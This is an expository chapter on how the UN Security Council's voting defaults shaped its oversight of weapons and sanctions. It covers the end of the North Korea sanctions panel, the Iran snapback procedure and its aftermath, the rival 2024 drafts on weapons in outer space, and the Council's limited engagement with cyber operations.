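The panel of experts was more vulnerable than the sanctions because the Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. The Council had created it in 2009, under resolution 1874, after North Korea's second nuclear test. Its eight members, appointed by the Secretary-General, analysed information on violations for the sanctions committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. Russia had supported every renewal. By early 2024, however, North Korea was supplying Russia with shells and missiles for the war in Ukraine, in breach of an arms embargo that Russia had voted for, and the panel was investigating the trade.

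The United States planned to put the next renewal to a vote on 22 March 2024 but postponed it for six days of talks, which apparently produced no revised text (Security Council Report, *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal*, 2024). On 28 March thirteen members voted for the draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The draft would have extended the panel's mandate until 30 April 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. Lederer (2024) reported that the veto effectively abolished monitoring by UN experts but left the sanctions in place.

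The United States, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom called the veto an attempt to silence "independent, objective investigations" in their *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (2024), published by the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN. Russia replied that the panel was biased and that the sanctions no longer reflected reality. Russia already disliked open-ended sanctions before the war in Ukraine, as the 2019 draft shows, but it had accepted the panel until the panel began to examine Russia's own conduct.

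During the talks, Russia had also asked that the sanctions themselves require renewal every year. If the other members had agreed, a single veto could have ended all the sanctions within a year, and Russia would no longer have had to persuade the United States to lift them. The United States and its allies refused, and the panel ended.

### A monitoring team outside the UN

In October 2024 eleven states announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They did not need a Council resolution because any government may investigate breaches of UN sanctions and publish what it finds.

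The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team estimated that Russian ships had carried as many as nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition from North Korea in 2024. According to the team, North Korea had also sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles and more than 11,000 troops, and Russia had in return supplied air defence equipment and more than a million barrels of refined oil, at least twice the annual limit. The second report, that October, covered North Korean cyber theft and North Korean workers who take remote computing jobs under false identities.

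The UN panel would have struggled to publish the first report in that form, because its members included a Russian and a Chinese expert who could delay or weaken findings about their own countries. Their presence also made the panel's conclusions difficult to dismiss. The new team lacks that advantage. Its eleven members are the United States and ten of its allies or close partners, so a government in Africa or South-East Asia may treat their report as one side's case. The team can pass its findings to the sanctions committee, but the committee has no duty to discuss them, and Russia and China can stop it from acting on them.

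### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the Council's main source of information on nuclear violations. Most states without nuclear weapons have a safeguards agreement with the agency, under which its inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. If the agency finds that a state has broken the agreement, the IAEA statute requires the agency's 35-member Board of Governors to report this to the Security Council. Each board member has one vote, and none has a veto.

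A referral does not oblige the Council to act. The board reported North Korea in February 2003, shortly after the country announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Council adopted no resolution until North Korea tested missiles in July 2006. The Council acted sooner after Iran's referral. An exile group had disclosed a secret Iranian enrichment plant in 2002, and in February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. All five permanent members voted in favour. Resolution 1737 imposed sanctions that December and created a committee to oversee them. Resolution 1929 widened the sanctions in June 2010 and added a panel of experts.

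In July 2015 Iran, the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran wanted the UN sanctions lifted, but the United States feared that Russia or China would veto reimposing them if Iran cheated.

### How snapback works

The Council solved the problem in resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, by changing the question members would vote on. Instead of asking whether to restore the sanctions, they would vote on whether to keep them lifted. The procedure, known as snapback, has four steps:

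1. A state that takes part in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another.
2. If no member has proposed a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. The Council votes on the draft within thirty days of the notification.
4. If the draft fails, the old sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

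At the third step, a veto restores the sanctions. In 1946 Baruch wanted violations exempted from the veto. The drafters of 2015 achieved much the same result within the Council's voting rules. They also let any participant start the process without proving its complaint, which left Iran's sanctions relief dependent on the good faith of each Western government.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018. In August 2020 his administration tried to trigger snapback anyway, arguing that resolution 2231 still listed the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, including France and the United Kingdom. The president of the Council proposed no draft resolution, the Secretary-General took no steps to restore the sanctions, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The sanctions were supposed to return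 automatically at the end of the snapback process, but the 2020 attempt had no effect because almost nobody accepted that the United States could start that process.

### August and September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had remained in the agreement, so they had a stronger claim to trigger snapback, but that right would expire with resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Iran had begun to exceed the agreed limits in 2019, after the American withdrawal, and by 2025 its stock of enriched uranium was more than forty times the limit. On 12 June the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, but did not refer it to the Council. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States did so on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

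| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August | France, Germany and the United Kingdom notify the Council, which starts the thirty days |
| 8 September | South Korea, as president, introduces a draft to keep the sanctions lifted |
| 19 September | The draft fails, with 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions |
| 26 September | A Chinese and Russian draft to extend resolution 2231 for six months fails by the same count |
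| 27 September | The sanctions return at 8 p.m. in New York |

South Korea did not immediately schedule a vote on its draft because talks on an interim deal were continuing (Security Council Report, 2025). The three European governments had offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let the inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed negotiations with the United States. In early September Iran and the IAEA agreed on practical arrangements for inspections, but the Europeans considered these insufficient.

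Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for the South Korean draft on 19 September, according to Mishra (2025). After the vote, the American delegate said that the sanctions would now return unless the Council took further action, according to the United Nations summary. A week later, Russia and China tried to prevent this with their draft for a six-month extension, which also failed. In the debate, Pakistan's delegate argued that more time was essential for diplomacy and called a "technical extension" the only logical step, according to the United Nations account.

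Both drafts fell five votes short of passing, so the sanctions would have come back even if no state had held a veto. Under the ordinary procedure, the Europeans would have needed nine votes for sanctions and no veto from Russia or China. Snapback also changed the effect of abstaining, since the abstentions of Guyana and South Korea in practice helped to restore the sanctions.

### Two permanent members reject the result

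Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, told the Council after the vote on 26 September that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", as RFE/RL (2025) reported. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes the two sides of the dispute. China and Russia argue that the three European states had no right to trigger snapback and did not follow the correct procedure. They conclude that the sanctions relief never ended, that resolution 2231 expired as planned on 18 October 2025, and that the Council no longer has the Iranian nuclear issue before it. The Europeans and most other members reply that the trigger was valid, so the old sanctions, the committee and its panel have been restored.

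The Europeans have the stronger textual argument. Russia and China complain that the Europeans broke their own promises on sanctions relief and skipped the agreement's dispute procedure. In resolution 2231, however, the Council encouraged participants to use that procedure but did not require it before a complaint. The UN Secretariat also treated the sanctions as restored and put the committee's website and sanctions list back online, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. No court has ruled on the question, and Russia calls the Secretariat's position unlawful.

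In March 2026 Russia and China declared in a joint statement that the Council "cannot proceed to re-establish the 1737 Committee or its Panel of Experts". The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* quotes the statement and adds that the committee, unlike the panel, has no fixed term. Russia and China therefore could not end the committee by letting its term run out, but they could keep it from working. The deadlock over chairs left the committee without a chair. Appointing the experts also requires the consent of all fifteen Council members, and the panel had no members throughout its first year.

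They could not prevent the Council from discussing the subject. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that Resolution 1737 requires a report on the committee's work every 90 days. The Council's presidents scheduled these briefings in March and June. Russia demanded a procedural vote each time, and again before another Iran meeting in July. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the agenda passed all three times, with eleven votes in favour, two against and two abstentions.

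At the June meeting, Liberia proposed that the Secretary-General set up temporary reporting by UN staff. In a separate joint statement, Bahrain, Denmark, France, Greece, Latvia, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States called on every UN member to apply the restored sanctions, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026).

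### The panel that never met

The panel returned when the UN sanctions on Iran were restored in September 2025, but its fixed term again meant that it would end unless the Council renewed it. On 17 September 2026 the United States proposed a one-year extension. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. The mandate ran out on 26 September.

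Russia and China were vetoing the renewal of a body that, in their view, did not exist. To avoid contradicting themselves, they first objected to the meeting. According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, Russia's delegation told the Council that the item was no longer on its agenda and that the session had no legal basis. The American delegate accused both countries of trying to stifle reporting on their own activities. The veto changed little in practice because there were no experts to dismiss, but it meant that none could be appointed without a new resolution.

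Eight days before the vote, the IAEA board had referred Iran to the Security Council. Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, called it the first such referral in twenty years. The 2006 referral had led to sanctions within eleven months. This time, two permanent members, Russia and China, held that the Iranian file was closed. At a meeting the next day, they again opposed reviving the sanctions committee, according to Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*.

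The restored sanctions still require states to freeze certain Iranian assets and refuse arms deals with Tehran, and they impose penalties for developing ballistic missiles, according to *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Lederer, 2026). The European Union and Britain put the sanctions back into their own laws within days of their return in 2025. China and Russia, two of Iran's most important partners, do not consider themselves bound by them. After the vetoes, the United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel within the committee and concentrate on getting a chair appointed and updating the list of sanctions targets. By 1 October it was seeking a new multilateral monitoring body, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026).

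The nuclear inspectors have lost access too, but not because of the veto. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, and by July, Security Council Report found that inspections had stopped everywhere except at the Bushehr power station. The IAEA could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Snapback restored the legal ban on enrichment but could not make Iran admit inspectors.

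### Writing the default

The table compares the main measures by what happens if the Council takes no further decision.

| Measure | If the Council does nothing | Who could block a change | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria's duty to disarm (resolution 2118) | It continues | Any permanent member, by vetoing repeal | The duty and the OPCW's inspections |
| Inquiry into attacks in Syria (2235) | It ends when its mandate expires | Any permanent member, by vetoing renewal | Its findings, and a new team at the OPCW |
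| Sanctions on North Korea (1718 to 2397) | They continue | Any permanent member, by vetoing relief | The sanctions, in law |
| Panel on North Korea (1874) | It ends when its mandate expires | Any permanent member, by vetoing renewal | A team of eleven states outside the UN |
| Relief from sanctions on Iran (2231) | It ends thirty days after a complaint | Any permanent member, by vetoing continued relief | The old sanctions, which Russia and China reject |
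| Panel on Iran (1929, restored in 2025) | It has no experts and expires after a year | Any of the fifteen members over appointments; any permanent member over renewal | A committee without a chair |

Whoever drafts a measure therefore decides which side will have to win the next vote. An investigating body is safest if its mandate lasts as long as the sanctions it monitors and the Secretary-General can appoint its staff without the committee's consent. A standing organisation that decides by majority, such as the OPCW, is safer still, but it needs a treaty and cannot impose the Council's penalties.

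Countries do not always obey sanctions that stay in force by default. North Korea has kept building missiles despite them, and Russia has openly traded arms with it. Sanctions without monitors still have some effect, because banks and shipping companies check their customers against the UN lists. But smugglers change the names of ships and companies, and the lists go out of date unless all fifteen committee members agree to amend them.

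Measures with no expiry date can also outlast the reasons for them. In 1993 the lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto", the power of one permanent member to keep a measure in force after most of the Council has stopped supporting it. The standard example was Iraq, where the United States and Britain could keep sanctions in place even though they caused civilians great hardship and the other three permanent members wanted to ease them. In 2000 the Council put a twelve-month limit on an arms embargo against Ethiopia and Eritrea, and expiry dates became more common afterwards.

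The permanent members understand these effects when they negotiate, so they also bargain over the default. Russia accepted a one-year mandate for the inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, and might well have vetoed a permanent one. It accepted snapback in 2015 as part of an agreement that it wanted and that would expire in ten years. Russia and China have less reason to accept a snapback clause again after losing the votes of September 2025. Western governments also have less reason to trust a panel that needs renewing every year.

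## Weapons in outer space

The Council acted against weapons programmes in Syria, North Korea and Iran only after they were well under way. In 2024 the United States asked it to act earlier, against a nuclear weapon that Russia was allegedly developing for use in space but had not yet put into orbit. The Council voted three times that spring and adopted nothing.

### What the 1967 treaty forbids

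The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has 116 parties, including all five permanent members. Under Article IV, they may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in Earth orbit, install them on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. The treaty also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and bans military bases and weapons tests there.

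Under the Outer Space Treaty, a state may still put conventional weapons in orbit, such as a satellite that fires projectiles at other satellites. It may build missiles that hit satellites from the ground, and its nuclear missiles may pass through space on the way to their targets. The treaty bans placing a nuclear weapon in orbit, but not designing or building one for that purpose. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union deployed a missile whose warhead would come down before completing an orbit, and the United States accepted that this did not breach Article IV. No party has a right to inspect another's satellites before launch or in orbit.

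The superpowers gave up little by accepting the ban in 1967, since missiles on the ground could deliver a warhead more cheaply and accurately than a bomb in orbit. They also knew that a nuclear explosion in space could damage satellites. An American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962 had damaged several, because the Earth's magnetic field trapped the radiation and the satellites kept flying through it.

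### The American warning

In February 2024 the White House said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but had not deployed it, and that deploying it would breach the Outer Space Treaty. Press reports, and later American officials, described the weapon as nuclear. President Putin denied that Russia intended to put nuclear weapons in space. About 9,500 satellites were at risk, according to *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty* (Kuramitsu, 2024).

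The United States and Japan then drafted a resolution and negotiated it with the other members for about five weeks. The final text, which listed 65 sponsors (UN Security Council, 2024), would have created no new legal duty. Its main paragraphs used verbs such as "urges", "calls upon" and "affirms", and the Council would have decided only to keep the matter under consideration.

Paragraph 4 affirmed that parties must obey the Outer Space Treaty, including Article IV. Paragraph 6 went further than the treaty by calling on all states not to develop weapons of mass destruction "specifically designed to be placed in orbit". This was the most useful part of the draft, because once such a weapon is in orbit, other governments cannot inspect it and would struggle to remove it safely. But the draft provided for no inspections, so other states would still have had to rely on American intelligence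 to know whether Russia was complying.

### The amendment and the veto

The Council met on 24 April. Russia and China proposed adding a paragraph that called on all states to prevent "for all time" the placement of any weapons in space, and the threat or use of force in space, from space against the Earth, or from the Earth against objects in space. The paragraph also called on states to negotiate verifiable, legally binding agreements at an early date.

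The Council's rules require it to vote on this kind of amendment before the draft itself. The UN Security Council's *9616th meeting* (2024) records seven votes in favour (Algeria, China, Ecuador, Guyana, Mozambique, Russia and Sierra Leone) and seven against (France, Japan, Malta, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States). Switzerland abstained, although it supports a ban on placing conventional weapons in space. The amendment fell two votes short of adoption.

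Thirteen members then voted for the original draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The draft would have passed if Russia had abstained. It would have been the Council's first resolution on outer space, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt First-Ever Resolution on Arms Race*.

The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that Russia had blocked the Council from reaffirming a duty Russia already had. If Russia was following the rules, she asked, "What could they possibly be hiding?" The veto is weak evidence that the weapon exists. A government with no such project would have given up little by voting yes, but the United States had proposed the draft within weeks of accusing Russia, and Russia may have refused simply because a yes vote would have looked like accepting a warning.

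Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, called the draft a roof without walls. In his view, the United States and its allies had singled out weapons of mass destruction, which the Outer Space Treaty already banned, to hide their refusal to ban other weapons. He pointed out that Washington had for years blocked a treaty on those other weapons that Russia and China had proposed in 2008. China, which abstained, agreed with what the draft said about the Outer Space Treaty but considered the draft incomplete.

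Nebenzia also objected that the draft merely repeated existing law and that it used the Council to impose restrictions found nowhere else, including in the treaty. These objections are hard to reconcile, but each is true of a different paragraph. The second is more serious and resembles the arguments over resolution 1540, though paragraph 6, to which it applies, was only a recommendation.

His charge that the draft ignored other weapons was overstated. Paragraph 3 stressed the need for further measures, including legally binding ones, to prevent an arms race in space "in all its aspects". South Korea thought this covered other weapons. But the draft did not say that states should keep conventional weapons out of space, and the Western powers were unwilling to say so.

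They had substantive reasons. Japan's ambassador, Kazuyuki Yamazaki, argued that nobody could verify compliance with the Russian and Chinese treaty, and that the treaty would not cover threats such as Russia's 2021 test, when it destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile fired from the ground. The amendment had a similar gap, because a state that shoots down its own satellite is not using force against anyone else. Britain preferred to develop binding and non-binding norms of responsible behaviour.

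### Russia's own draft

The veto led to a General Assembly debate on 6 May, where Russia and the United States accused each other of militarising space. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution on the Prevention of an Arms Race* (2024) describes a wider split in that debate between states that wanted to negotiate a treaty and states that preferred to begin with norms because governments could not agree on what counts as a weapon in space.

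By then Russia was already negotiating its own draft. It had circulated the text on 30 April and held one round of talks on 2 May. A week later it put a revised version under the silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a member objects by a deadline. Japan objected on 13 May, and the same day Russia put forward a slightly revised text for a vote.

Most of the text came from the draft Russia had vetoed. The version that the United Nations published differs from the American and Japanese one mainly as follows:

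| Subject | American and Japanese draft, April | Russian draft, May |
|---|---|---|
| Placing weapons of mass destruction in space | Affirms the treaty's ban | Same wording |
| Developing them for use in orbit | Calls on states not to | Same wording |
| The danger it stresses | Detonating or using such a weapon in space | Placing one there |
| Weapons of any kind | No specific clause | Calls for urgent measures to prevent their placement |
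| A new treaty | Stresses the need for further measures, some of them binding | Calls for a binding agreement "at the earliest possible date" |
| International law in space | Reaffirms that it applies and urges states to comply | Drops the first statement, keeps the second |
| Vote | 13–1–1, vetoed | 7–7–1, too few votes |

Russia had thus copied word for word the clause on developing weapons, the only new restriction on states in the April text. That makes it hard to believe that Russia vetoed the April text because of its legal objection to this clause.

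When the Council voted on 20 May, every member voted as it had on the amendment. The UN Security Council's *9630th meeting* (2024) shows that the Western case against the draft was also weak in places. The American delegate, Robert Wood, said the draft failed to reaffirm the basic obligations of the Outer Space Treaty, although paragraph 5 did so in the same words as the American text. He also objected to a binding mechanism that nobody could verify, but the draft contained no mechanism and called for "reliably verifiable" agreements. That criticism applied better to the treaty Russia and China had proposed in 2008, which the draft did not mention.

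South Korea argued more convincingly that many space systems have both civilian and military uses, so it is hard to define a weapon in space or check whether a state has put one there. For example, a satellite that can approach another to repair it can also damage it. Malta objected mainly to the way Russia had negotiated, and Yamazaki quoted Nebenzia's own statement of 24 April that decisions on space security should involve all UN members.

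Wood openly accused Russia of developing a satellite carrying a nuclear device, an accusation Thomas-Greenfield had only hinted at in April. He also said that four days earlier Russia had launched a probable anti-satellite weapon into the same orbit as an American government satellite. He offered no evidence for either claim. If the second claim was correct, the launch was the kind of deployment that Russia had asked states to prevent in its own draft, but it did not breach Article IV unless the satellite carried a nuclear weapon or another weapon of mass destruction.

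### How the rival drafts shifted the blame

Nebenzia told the Western members before the vote in May that it was their "moment of truth", and that failing to support the draft would show they wanted a free hand to militarise space. Russia could expect to lose, since seven members had rejected the same clause four weeks earlier. The vote was still useful to Russia because it put France, the United Kingdom and the United States on record against a call to keep all weapons out of space, so each side could now accuse the other of voting against peace in space.

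The Russian draft's failure by two votes also benefited the Western powers. Because it received only seven of the nine votes it needed, the votes of the United States, France and the United Kingdom against it did not count as vetoes. The Assembly therefore did not have to debate the May vote, as it had debated Russia's veto, and France and the United Kingdom kept their record of casting no vetoes since 1989. If two more members had supported the draft, the three would have had to abstain or veto it.

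Algeria, Ecuador, Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone voted for all three texts. Most of them said in April that the draft and the amendment dealt with different parts of the same problem, and the wording of both is consistent with that view. But a compromise would have required either the United States to accept a clause on conventional weapons or Russia to accept a text without one.

It is less clear that the United States wanted a veto. Japan said the sponsors had chosen a narrow subject so that all fifteen members could agree, and their concessions to other members support this. But the sponsors held the vote knowing Russia's objections, and the United States benefited from Russia's isolation afterwards. In 1948 and 1952, the United States had also put drafts to a vote knowing that the Soviet Union would probably veto them.

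Neither text would have produced a rule soon, because both referred the negotiation of any treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Conference decides by consensus and has not completed a treaty since the 1990s. The 2008 proposal had already been stalled there for sixteen years.

### What the Assembly added

On 2 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the same subject as the vetoed draft by 167 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Weapons of mass destruction in outer space*, 2024). Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria voted against it, the United Nations reported.

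The Assembly also adopts a resolution each year calling for practical measures against an arms race in space. The Russian and Chinese amendment took its language from this resolution, which passed in 2024 by 128 votes to 50, with 8 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. At least 102 of the UN's 193 members must have voted for both Assembly resolutions, so the five elected Council members that supported both sides' texts were in line with most of the UN.

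The United States moved further from the majority in December 2025, when it joined Israel and Ukraine in opposing a resolution on transparency and confidence-building measures in space. The resolution passed by 173 votes to 3, and the United Nations recorded one abstention, by Argentina. Such measures are voluntary and include sharing information about launches and space policy. They are close to what Western governments had offered in 2024 as an alternative to a ban.

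### Weapons in orbit

In September 2026 the United States disclosed that it had weapons in orbit (Trevithick and Altman, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, 2026). President Trump said on 1 December, "We test weapons in space", and the Air Force secretary has also confirmed testing (Arete News, *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes*, 2026). These statements support part of Russia's case in 2024, that Washington opposed a wider ban because it wanted to keep such weapons for itself.

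China's conduct was also inconsistent with the amendment it had sponsored. In October 2026 it tested a weapon fired from a satellite, apparently against a missile launched from the Earth. *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America’s Top Commander* (Altman, 2026) quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, as saying that China tried to disguise the test with a launch from the ground. It is unclear whether the weapon hit anything. Paparo called the test the first use of a weapon from space, although the United States had earlier accused Russia of firing a projectile from a satellite.

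That same month the Assembly's disarmament committee again approved two resolutions that China sponsors, the one on practical measures and another that encourages states to pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space. China's foreign ministry welcomed the result on 30 October, Cao (2026) reported in *外交部：愿推动外空探索成果惠及全人类* for the state news agency Xinhua. Such a pledge no longer restrains a state once it can say that a rival has gone first. China could cite the American disclosure, but the satellite that reportedly fired the weapon was already in orbit in August, before that disclosure.

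Russia and Belarus criticised Golden Dome, the American plan for a missile shield that includes interceptors in space, at the same session, according to Vesti's *Россия и Белоруссия выступают против милитаризации в космосе*. Interceptors would make the broader ban hard to write. Their owner can describe them as missile defence, but an interceptor that can hit a missile in flight may also be able to hit a satellite.

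None of the American or Chinese weapons described so far is known to be nuclear, so none clearly breaches Article IV. Governments agreed to Article IV's ban before any of them had much use for a bomb in orbit. By 2024, several had or were developing conventional weapons for space, and a ban on these would have required them to give them up. A second year of UN talks on preventing conflict in space ended in Geneva with little progress, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), which summarises a report by the trade publication Breaking Defense.

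## Cyber operations

In a cyber operation, a government or a private group breaks into, disrupts or damages computer systems. Security Council members have discussed such operations since 2016 without adopting a separate text. The rival drafts on space weapons came to a vote, but no draft on cyber operations has, so no permanent member has needed to cast a veto.

### The meetings

Spain and Senegal convened the first meeting on cyber security, in the informal Arria format, on 28 November 2016. Security Council Report lists 23 meetings on technology between then and the end of 2025. Fourteen were informal, thirteen of them in the Arria format. Ten of the 23 were about cyber operations or hacking tools, judging by their titles. Three of those ten were formal: open debates in June 2021 and June 2024, and a briefing in November 2024 on attacks against hospitals using ransomware, software that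 locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

The Council has no agenda item for technology and receives no regular report on it, so it meets on technology when a member chooses the subject, often for its month as president. The members that have chosen cyber security have mostly been elected ones, such as Estonia and South Korea.

Resolution 2341 of February 2017, on counter-terrorism, is the only Security Council resolution that uses the word "cybersecurity". It calls on states to reduce the risk of terrorist attacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and to prepare for such attacks. The Council's only text on technology as a subject in itself is a presidential statement on science from October 2024.

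Estonia held the first open debate on 29 June 2021, by video link. Most speakers repeated positions from earlier General Assembly talks: that international law applies to computer networks, that states should follow the voluntary norms agreed there, and that poorer countries need help. They said little about what the Council itself might do. Germany, which was not a member, went further than most by suggesting sanctions to deter attacks. The Moscow Times' *US, Russia at Odds as UN Council Confronts Threat of Cyberattacks* (2021) describes a Western suspicion that Russia, with Chinese backing, wanted a new treaty to limit free expression online.

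By the second debate, on 20 June 2024, Russia had invaded Ukraine and ransomware gangs had disrupted hospitals and governments in many countries. Almost 70 speakers took part, according to UN Press, and many described particular attacks. Stéphane Duguin, head of the CyberPeace Institute, a Swiss non-governmental organisation that tracks attacks, recalled the malware that struck a satellite internet service in Ukraine in February 2022 (UN Security Council, *9662nd meeting*, 2024). The malware also cut off a German energy company's remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines.

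South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, cited a finding by the UN panel on North Korea that hacking paid for 40 per cent of the country's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Russia's veto had ended that panel less than two months earlier.

Cho wanted the Council to request regular reports on cyber threats, consider these threats in all its work, and eventually hold meetings on operations that break international law and endanger peace. Security Council Report noted at the time that some of these proposals came from an informal meeting in April. The 2024 debate was much more practical than the 2021 one, but it led to no standing arrangement, and by March 2026 the Council still had no regular reporting on the subject.

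### The statement Estonia dropped

After the 2021 debate, Estonia drafted a presidential statement. According to Security Council Report's *February 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022), Estonia circulated the text to the members, but according to the organisation's later study, it sounded them out one at a time. According to both accounts, the members could not settle their differences. Estonia dropped the statement, and the Council never formally considered it.

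The draft expressed concern about the harm that malicious cyber activity could do to international peace, called on states to cooperate, and acknowledged progress in the Assembly. Some members worried that any Council text would interfere with the Assembly's talks, but the main obstacle was a paragraph on how international law applies to what states do in cyberspace.

All five permanent members have accepted in UN expert groups that international law, including the Charter, applies to cyber operations, but they disagree about how it applies. They disagree especially about Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself if "an armed attack occurs". France, the United Kingdom and the United States judge a cyber operation by its scale and effects. On this view, an operation that causes a nuclear meltdown, opens a dam above a town or makes aircraft crash could be an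 armed attack, and the victim could reply with force. But the United States thinks that an attack by a private group can trigger the right of self-defence, while France requires a state to be behind it, directly or indirectly.

China wants states to handle the question of how international law applies to cyber operations "with prudence", to avoid legitimising conflict. Russia says there is no consensus that malicious use of computers can count as an armed attack. In the 2021 debate, it accused certain states of claiming that the law applies automatically so that they could justify sanctions and possibly force.

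The fear has some basis, since a cyberattack is easy to blame on the wrong party and an armed response is hard to reverse. But blocking the statement did little to reduce the danger. A state that believes it is under armed attack does not need the Council's permission to defend itself, and the three Western governments had already published their interpretation of Article 51. Russia and China's objection was enough to block a presidential statement, and it kept that interpretation out of a Council text, where it would have gained authority.

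### Complaints from states

Governments that accuse another state of a cyber operation usually do no more than write to the Council. Georgia came closer than most to getting a discussion. In October 2019 a large cyberattack hit its government, courts, media and private companies. On 21 February 2020 Georgia described the attack in a letter that called for an appropriate international reaction but did not formally request a meeting. It then informally asked some Council members whether they could raise the matter.

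The members considered an open briefing, but some had reservations about meeting in public, and they seem to have thought the incident too small to justify it. They instead discussed the attack under "any other business" in closed consultations on 5 March, more than four months after it happened. There was no formal outcome. Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States told the press afterwards that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia denied this and said that nobody had offered evidence.

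In September 2022 Albania informed the Council that it had broken off diplomatic relations with Iran over a "heavy cyberattack" on Albanian government systems, which Iran denied carrying out. Albania was an elected member at the time and could have called a meeting by itself. Security Council Report's study mentions no meeting on the attack, but in May 2023 Albania and the United States held an Arria-formula meeting on how states should behave when cyberattacks hit critical infrastructure.

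Other letters accuse more powerful states. Iran has blamed Israel and the United States for Stuxnet, the malware that targeted its nuclear facilities. In September 2025 Moldova accused Russia of cyberattacks and disinformation around its parliamentary elections.

Security Council Report found that few such letters invoke Article 39, the first step towards sanctions. None of the examples it cites calls an incident a "use of force" or an "armed attack", and the states that sent the letters have rarely asked the Council to meet. One reason is that states want to be very sure of their evidence before they accuse another government. There are probably political reasons too. A small state that calls an incident an armed attack has to explain why it is not defending itself, and a request for sanctions on a permanent member or its ally would be vetoed.

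Requesting an investigation under Article 34 would be a milder step, and most of these complaints would qualify for one. Germany cited the article in the 2024 debate, but no government has used it for a cyber incident.

Lebanon's case went furthest in the Council. On 17 and 18 September 2024, pagers and other communication devices exploded across the country, killing dozens of people and wounding thousands. Lebanon blamed Israel and alleged that cyber operations had set the devices off remotely. It asked for an emergency meeting, Algeria pressed for one, and the Council met formally on 20 September under its existing item on the Middle East.

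It is doubtful how far the attack in Lebanon was a cyber operation, since the deaths came from explosives hidden in the devices. Several members nevertheless spoke about the danger of turning communications technology against civilians. The heavy casualties made the meeting hard to refuse, whereas Georgia could show only damaged websites and interrupted services. Lebanon also had an ally on the Council, and an existing agenda item covered it.

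### Who should deal with cyber threats

In the Council and its informal meetings in 2023 and 2024, governments took these positions:

| Government | What the Council should do | Where rules should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Respond promptly to real threats; hold no regular meetings on the subject | The Assembly's talks, leading to a binding treaty |
| China | Leave technical questions to specialised forums | UN talks open to all states, leading to binding norms |
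| France, United Kingdom, United States | Take account of cyber threats across its existing work | Existing law and the Assembly's voluntary norms |
| Germany | Investigate under Article 34 and help settle disputes | The same, with the Council's practice helping to build them |
| Brazil | Respond to specific incidents with tangible effects on peace | A single process in the Assembly |
| Egypt | Avoid setting norms and rules on states' behalf | Inclusive UN processes, mainly in the Assembly |
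| Mozambique | Set norms for states and companies | The Council too, through global cooperation |

Egypt warned that the Council should not act as "a legislative body", the same complaint that India and Pakistan made about resolution 1540 in 2004. On cyber operations, hardly any state disagrees. Switzerland, which wanted the Council to do more, said in the same debate that developing rules was the General Assembly's prerogative. South Korea, speaking for 63 states, including the three Western permanent members, and the European Union, said that the Council's role must reinforce and complement the Assembly's work. Mozambique was almost alone in asking the Council for new norms.

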